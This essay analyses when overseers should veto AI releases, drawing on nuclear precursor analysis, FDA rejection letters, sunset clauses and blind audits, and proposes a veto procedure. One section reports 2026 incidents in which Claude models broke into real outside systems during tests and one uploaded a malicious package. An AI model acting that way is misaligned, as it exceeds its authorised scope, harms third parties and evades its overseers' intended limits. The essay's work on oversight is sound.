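The risk threshold for a veto falls as the possible loss grows, so anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify blocking almost anything. If the loss is eight billion lives and the benefit is one life saved, the overseer should block at a risk of 1 in 8 billion. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was lower would take 24 billion harmless trials.

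The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, a large enough promised reward makes the expected gain greater than the loss of the wallet.

The same reasoning also rules out the veto. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that one can just as easily imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe. For example, a blocked AI model might have helped scientists stop a pandemic.

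One proposed limit is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. But small risks add up. An overseer who ignores a risk of 1 in 20,000 on each of 1,000 actions has accepted a total risk of about 5 percent.

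Another proposal is to cap the loss so that expected harm can't be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme outcomes could make the expected damage from climate change infinite under some assumptions, and William Nordhaus replied that the result held only in special conditions. With a cap set at the loss of every human life, the threshold is still 1 in 8 billion.

Stephen Gardiner's 2006 proposal is more useful in practice. He would let people plan for the worst case only when they can't estimate probabilities reliably, the worst case is unacceptable, and they have relatively little to gain by taking the risk. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic. An overseer could apply this last condition by listing the steps that would lead to the harm, with evidence for each, and holding claims about harm from delay to the same standard. People disagree about whether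 there is little to gain from advanced AI.

### Testing the steps separately

Suppose an overseer fears that someone will use a new model to start a deadly outbreak within two years. The overseer might put the chance of a serious attempt at 10 percent, the chance that the attacker gets past the model's filters at 50 percent, the chance that the model's help turns failure into success at 2 percent, and the chance that the disease then spreads widely at 20 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000.

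Nobody can test that total, but hired attackers can test the filters, and a laboratory trial with harmless materials can measure how much the model helps. If the trial raises the third figure from 2 to 10 percent, the total rises to 0.1 percent. The overseer can also forecast the trial's result and be scored within months.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An attacker who can get past the filters is probably more skilled than average, so a trial with beginners may understate the probability of the third step. A chain also leaves out routes that nobody thought of, so the product is too low.

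In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to forecast the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median forecast was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected that to happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. Their error on the part of the forecast that could be checked is a reason to trust their timing less, but it doesn't show whether 1.5 percent is too high or too low.

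### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close ordinary failures at nuclear plants came to disaster. It calls these failures precursors. In 1978, a review committee recommended studying precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The next year, operators at Three Mile Island let a reactor's core overheat and partly melt, and the NRC set up the programme in response.

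Plant owners must report certain failures. Analysts enter these failures into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. If a part was broken but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

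The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows how few reports matter. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, of which 141 dropped out at the first screening. Analysts found nine precursors among the other 24 and a tenth through an inspection. Over ten years they found 74 precursors, but two of these accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, a difference that a count of near misses would have hidden.

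The worst event on the NRC's list of significant precursors is a fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, in 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables, which disabled all the emergency cooling for one reactor. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 40 percent.

The list has 57 events, the first in 1969 and the most recent in 2002. Their probabilities add up to about one expected case of core damage, and one occurred, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out. This comparison is a rough check on calibration for a harm too rare to study directly. It is weak evidence, because one accident is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Two events also account for most of the total, and the analysts knew how each event had ended when they made the estimates.

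The description of a near miss can be more useful than its probability. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it. Analysts later rated the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score on the list. Warning other plants about the valve would have been more useful than that score.

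Precursor analysis depends on evidence from systems that are running. Engineers learned about stuck valves from working reactors, and a complete ban on reactors would have ended both the danger and this source of evidence.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan describes the danger that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, and says "we can't rule it out."

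The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow class of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives staff time to notice if someone is copying a file as large as the model. The company accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

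OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. *ChatGPT Agent* reports that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements might together have given the system this ability.

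The test results were mixed. The agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, though all of them beat the human average of 40 percent. It was OpenAI's best model at correcting faulty lab protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42 percent. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it got four right, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts found that its mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months. OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording almost exactly in *GPT-5*.

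"Cannot rule out" is a weak standard for a veto, because tests can almost never rule a capability out. A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws in one test, but when other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

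The standard was easier to defend in 2025 because the vetoes were narrow. Both companies released their models, and most users lost nothing. A small chance of a mass-casualty attack can justify blocking questions about weapons even if it would not justify withholding the whole product. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

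### What later tests found

The best test of the 2025 worry is a trial that began that June. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers.

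Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A dramatic effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The trial tested beginners working alone, so it doesn't show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

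Computer-based tests had suggested a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The advantage disappeared on one task where everyone received the key scientific paper. An overseer who used tests like these to predict the laboratory results would probably have overestimated how much the models would help.

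The 2025 safeguards may therefore have come before novices could get much dangerous help, and Anthropic had said it wanted to develop them before it needed them. Models have since improved a lot. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could give specific, usable information that would save even experts substantial time, but still found it hard to say with full confidence whether any model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. By September it had concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did have that capability, though it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon.

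That second judgement rests on little testing. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If three experts all fail to get dangerous help from a model, as many as 63 percent of similar experts might still succeed, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

OpenAI's cybersecurity assessments moved the same way. After rating earlier models one level lower, the company announced in its post on critical cyber capabilities that it could not rule out the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then reported on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. With suitable tools, the model can find new flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets largely by itself. OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

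These later findings support the decision to prepare early. They don't prove that the 2025 models were dangerous, and a capability is only one step towards a catastrophe.

### Models that left their test environments

In 2026 AI developers had near misses of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

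Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

An analyst following the NRC's method would ask which safeguards failed and which remained. The barrier between the test and the internet failed, and so did the model's judgement. The damage then depended on whatever defences the outside systems had, how soon staff noticed, and what the task required. A more capable model or a more destructive task might have caused far more harm.

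The analyst couldn't calculate a probability of catastrophe, because nobody has a risk model of AI accidents comparable to the NRC's reactor models. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests ran safely. Four incidents that share a configuration error are closer to one warning than to four independent ones. But the models' failure to stop when the evidence suggested the targets were real is a separate problem that fixing the connection wouldn't solve.

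The incidents are strong evidence for checking that test systems are isolated and for monitoring models before release. They are weaker evidence for blocking a release, since the break-ins happened without a model being released. Developers also can't count on a near miss before a serious incident. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous capability might appear at the same time as its expected precursor, or so soon afterwards that the next scheduled test comes too late.

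### What delaying advanced AI might cost

An overseer who wants to delay AI much more capable than people also has to estimate *B*, the benefit lost by blocking something harmless. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that this loss could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest calculation, Bostrom considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97 percent.

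The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of delay improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch, but about 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime if average life expectancy is 40 years. Waiting makes sense while the first effect is larger. For a starting risk of 50 percent, a simple version of the model gives these results:

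| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | None |
| 10 percent | About 9 years |
| 50 percent | About 4 years |

In Bostrom's model, when progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the initial risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. Giving less weight to benefits in the distant future usually makes the best delay longer.

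Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. METR's point about theft weakens that plan, because a finished system could be stolen during the pause. A misaligned system could also do harm while developers are still testing it, as the 2026 incidents showed on a small scale.

The biggest omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent every later life, while a delay of a few years would prevent very few, so counting future people strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom acknowledges in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing a timeline would require considering other important factors. His 2003 work had shown that, when future people are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

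People alive today may also reject the gamble for themselves. Many would not trade a secure 40 years of life for a 4 percent chance of 1,400, even though the gamble offers more years on average, and they also care about their children and their societies. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people will quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that a partial view is worth studying as part of a fuller one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

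The estimate applies to a delay in the arrival of superintelligence for everyone. If competitors offer something similar, a veto on one company's model delays the benefits far less, and it may also prevent far less harm. An overseer who counts 62 million deaths for each year a single release is held back has to show that the veto would delay the cures by the same length of time.

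## Published reasons, expiry, appeal and outside audit

An overseer can hold back a drug, a crop or an AI model for years without having to justify the delay again. The methods for checking vetoes help only if overseers have to use them, and an overseer under pressure will tend to skip the checks that might embarrass it. To prevent that, standing rules could require the overseer to publish its reasons, make its vetoes expire, let applicants appeal, and have outsiders audit a sample of its decisions. Other fields have tried versions of all four rules, with mixed results.

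### The FDA's rejection letters

Until 2025, the FDA published its rejection letters ("complete response letters") only after approving the drug, if at all, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases that followed. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the press releases reflected only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency gave, or 14 percent. When the agency asked for a new clinical trial, companies left out the request about 40 percent of the time, according to the FDA.

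In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, all for drugs it had since approved. Because the batch left out drugs that were never approved, it made rejection look like a temporary obstacle. That September the agency released 89 more letters, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new ones promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the FDA had left most of the clinical and statistical criticism readable but blacked out most of the detail on manufacturing.

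In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler (2026) summarise the petition in *CRL Release Update*. Covington argued that publishing the letters breaks federal laws protecting confidential business information, and that the FDA had dropped a long-standing policy without explaining why. It said that at least 36 of 127 published letters on unapproved drugs concerned applications that nobody had previously disclosed. It also argued that competitors learn for free what the applicant paid to find out, and that a one-sided letter could cause a promising drug to lose funding. At a minimum, it asked that companies get notice and a chance to object before a letter appears. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* replies that Covington's examples of confidential information "make no sense".

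The FDA stopped publishing letters on unapproved drugs that month. It confirmed the pause in July, then released 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech. BioCentury counted 16 in *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). In early October, the FDA restated its commitment to transparency in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By 12 November, it seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again, as Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Liu adds that the agency has quietly shelved its voucher programme for fast reviews.

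The policy was fragile partly because it depended on one commissioner, Marty Makary, who has since left. Makary had asked Congress to write it into law. An earlier commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, decided against publishing the letters because of the number of staff needed to redact them.

In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts say that companies have become more open about rejections. Disc Medicine, for example, published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. The claim rests on the impressions of a few analysts, one of whom, Ritu Baral, had not yet seen a formal study. But it is plausible, because a company that misdescribes a rejection letter now risks a lawsuit, as Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns.

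All of this concerns the honesty of applicants, and nobody has yet shown that publication improves the FDA's own decisions. The letters give reasons, but they don't have to include a probability of harm or an estimate of what patients lose by waiting. Publication does let outsiders check how rejected drugs turned out. Sacks and colleagues could do this before the letters were public because the agency's own reviewers supplied the reasons. A consultant quoted by BioSpace expects the FDA to word its letters differently now that the public will read them, which could make them clearer or more guarded.

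Europe's drug regulator usually publishes a narrative report or a question-and-answer page when it refuses a drug. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal researcher interviewed in Craven's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026), wants the FDA to adopt a publication deadline, redaction standards and short neutral summaries. Such summaries would suit AI evaluators particularly well, because an evaluator's full reasons may include a working jailbreak.

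### Vetoes that lapse

A sunset clause is a legal provision that ends on a set date unless renewed. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless the legislature voted to keep them. About three dozen states adopted such laws, and roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

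Renewal easily becomes a formality. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that legally required reviews of regulations usually led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to carry out led to changes more often. This comparison may understate the value of required reviews, because agencies presumably choose to review rules they already doubt. There seems to be no reliable overall figure for how often a review is only a formality.

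Expiry dates can also fail to serve their purpose if too many are set at once. In January 2021 the US health department, which includes the FDA, issued a rule that would have made most of its regulations expire unless staff reviewed them on schedule. The next administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken many staff away from other work.

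The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would set time limits on a small number of serious vetoes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

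The June order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the expiry date would have made no difference. The other requirements might have mattered. Sexton (2026) complains in *Check Before Launch* that the administration never explained why it lifted the order or what had made the model safe.

A fresh finding can concern the same danger as before. If that danger remains, it is a good reason to renew the veto, but the overseer should have to show that it remains with a recent test. Someone other than the person who imposed the veto should judge the result.

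Expiry can also let a danger through, because a veto can end when the office runs out of time. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing. A large developer could easily keep CAISI busy until the deadline. Deadlines may also have rushed some drug approvals. If the harm would be irreversible, a missed deadline should send the case to another reviewer instead of letting the action go ahead.

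### Who may overrule, and what they must record

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold expected the next morning. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. A rule that the written objection must be passed on with the decision would at least have ensured that they received it.

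An overruled veto provides valuable evidence because the action goes ahead, but only if someone makes sure the outcome is recorded. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for a fatal muscle disease although the agency's reviewers thought the evidence too weak. The FDA published the internal memos, so both sides' reasoning is on record. It also required the manufacturer to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The deadline passed in 2021 without results, and the disagreement remained untested while patients took the drug.

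Hospitals have more overrides to learn from. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and excessive doses, and doctors can override the warnings. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors in outpatient clinics had overridden about 53 percent of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of patients' records and judged about half of the overrides appropriate, though the share varied a lot by type of alert. A hospital can use such results to drop the alerts that doctors rightly ignore and strengthen the ones they wrongly ignore. But because the reviewers relied on records, the results reflect their opinions of the overrides more than whether patients were harmed.

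Reversals that follow a change of leadership are harder to learn from. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency reversed two notable decisions made under former top officials, involving UniQure and Moderna. A new official may have seen better evidence or may weigh the same risk differently. Anyone who overrules a veto should therefore write down their own probability of harm. If it matches the original forecast, the two sides disagree about how much risk justifies a veto, and the outcome can't show which side was right.

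### Auditing decisions without knowing what they were

Reviewers judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 real cases, each with two versions that differed only in the severity of the injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. Knowing that an overseer blocked an action, or that an approved product later hurt people, is likely to influence an auditor in the same way.

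A blind audit avoids hindsight bias by giving reviewers the file as it stood just before the decision. They decide whether they would have blocked the action before comparing their answer with what happened. The audit must leave out famous cases such as Fable 5, because every qualified reviewer already knows the outcome.

The reviewers will disagree with the overseer fairly often even if the overseer is good. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent. An auditor should therefore have two panels judge some of the same files to measure how much disagreement is normal.

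Audit results also need to be scaled up to the full set of decisions before anyone draws conclusions from them. Suppose auditors examine 50 of Overseer A's 200 vetoes and 50 of its 800 approvals, and would have allowed 15 of the vetoed actions and blocked 4 of the approved ones. Scaled up, that is 60 of the 200 vetoes and 64 of the 800 approvals, so the auditors would have blocked slightly more actions than A did. They and A are about equally strict but disagree about which actions are dangerous. Comparing only the disagreement rates, 30 percent for vetoes and 8 percent for approvals, would make A look too cautious. With samples this small, the figure of 60 could be off by about 25 in either direction, and the true value of the 64 could easily be half or double that.

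Random sampling also finds few misses. Of A's 800 approvals, 10 were for harmful actions, so a random sample of 50 has only about an even chance of including any of them. The audit should also include the approvals that A rated riskiest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of AI companies that would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Auditors would choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry. The auditors' conclusions would lapse automatically once a key assumption stopped being true, so clearances would expire as well as vetoes. The paper also recommends a body to audit the auditors.

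Who pays the auditors also matters. In the Gujarat experiment, a reform made pollution auditors more truthful by assigning them to plants at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecking some of their readings. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

### What AI rules record in December 2026

Rules on AI releases are mostly designed to catch missed dangers. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies will therefore have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

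New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California has had a similar law since January 2026. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to do so (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

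The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market since August, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company can challenge a restriction in court, but the court would mainly ask whether the Commission had acted lawfully and given adequate reasons.

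| Rule | Does it record missed danger? | Does it record needless restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Unsettled until the standards appear | Unsettled until the standards appear |
| New York and California laws | Yes, through incident reports | No |
| Illinois law | Yes, through incident reports and later audits | No |
| EU powers over models | Yes, through evaluations and incident reports | Only if a company challenges a restriction |
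| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, through incident reports and audits | Partly, through stated reasons and hearings |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to recording both errors. At a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary would have to justify it, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill also defines acceptable protection by weighing the probability and size of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risks, which is the threshold rule in legal language. But none of the provisions Trahan's office describes requires anyone to estimate afterwards whether an order had been needed.

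The bill's rules for private verifiers, which would assess the largest developers, are less balanced. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. None of the listed grounds for losing a licence mentions needless restriction, so a verifier worried about its licence has an incentive to report every conceivable problem. Sexton worries about the opposite, that verifiers will become rubber stamps because the companies they assess pay them. Both pressures could operate at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

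Sexton also points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. Without that decision, there is no forecast to audit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. If it passed, it would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

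### When the record becomes a weapon

The main objection to all these rules is that they help people who want to silence warnings. An executive who wants a release to go ahead could use a list of false alarms to discredit the evaluator delaying it, while the dangers that evaluator caught would remain invisible.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how vulnerable such people can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests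 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public statements don't settle who is right. If the researchers are right, a confidentiality rule served to punish contact with an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI is right and it enforced an ordinary policy, its staff may have become more hesitant to raise concerns. Either way, employees need to know in advance what they may tell an outside auditor.

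Others think developers have hardly begun to refuse releases. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are approaching the risk limits companies set for themselves, and that independent bodies should help set those limits. If developers already refuse too rarely, an accountability system that checked only for false alarms would discourage refusals further.

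Judging vetoes in groups removes much of the danger of misjudging an overseer. If the right threshold is 2 percent, 98 of every 100 vetoes at exactly that level of risk will be false alarms. A single false alarm is therefore no evidence of bad judgement, but a group of them can be. Suppose an overseer blocks 100 actions, giving each a 5 percent chance of doing harm, and replays in a sealed copy show that all 100 would have been harmless. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result was only 0.6 percent.

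For the same reason, no organisation should punish a single false alarm. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A company could likewise protect honest warnings while punishing people who falsify records. Brundage and colleagues want similar legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and California's law already protects whistleblowers at AI developers.

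Auditors should also examine approvals as strictly as vetoes. Otherwise the only errors on record will be mistaken vetoes, and an overseer can look better just by approving more.

### A sample procedure

This procedure is for an evaluation team or government office that issues about 200 vetoes a year. Its numbers are starting points. A company whose filter blocks millions of requests would apply the expiry and appeal rules to each category of blocked request.

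1. Before deciding, the reviewer fills in a veto record, including the probability of harm with and without the veto. Someone else sets the threshold.
2. The office gives the applicant its reasons on the day of the veto and publishes a summary within 30 days. The applicant has five working days to mark trade secrets, and the office decides what to remove. Dangerous details go in a sealed annex that the appeal panel and auditors can read.
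3. The veto lapses after 45 days unless a second reviewer renews it on the basis of a recent test. If the feared harm is irreversible, a missed deadline sends the case to the appeal panel, which has seven days to decide, and the veto stays in force until then.
4. The applicant may appeal once in each 45-day period. Three people with no stake in the action decide within 14 days.
5. Only one named official may overrule a veto or the appeal panel. The official does so in writing, attaches the original objection and gives their own probability of harm. A named member of staff records the outcome on a date set in advance.
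6. Each year outside auditors receive 50 vetoes and 50 approvals chosen at random, plus the 25 other approvals with the highest forecast risk. The office removes its decisions from the files. The auditors publish how many decisions of each kind they would have reversed, scaling the random samples up to the year's totals.
7. Nobody loses pay, promotion or a job over one honest false alarm or one honest miss. Managers may act on a pattern across at least 50 scored forecasts, or on a falsified record.
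8. Any member of staff may take a warning and its supporting evidence to the auditors without asking permission.
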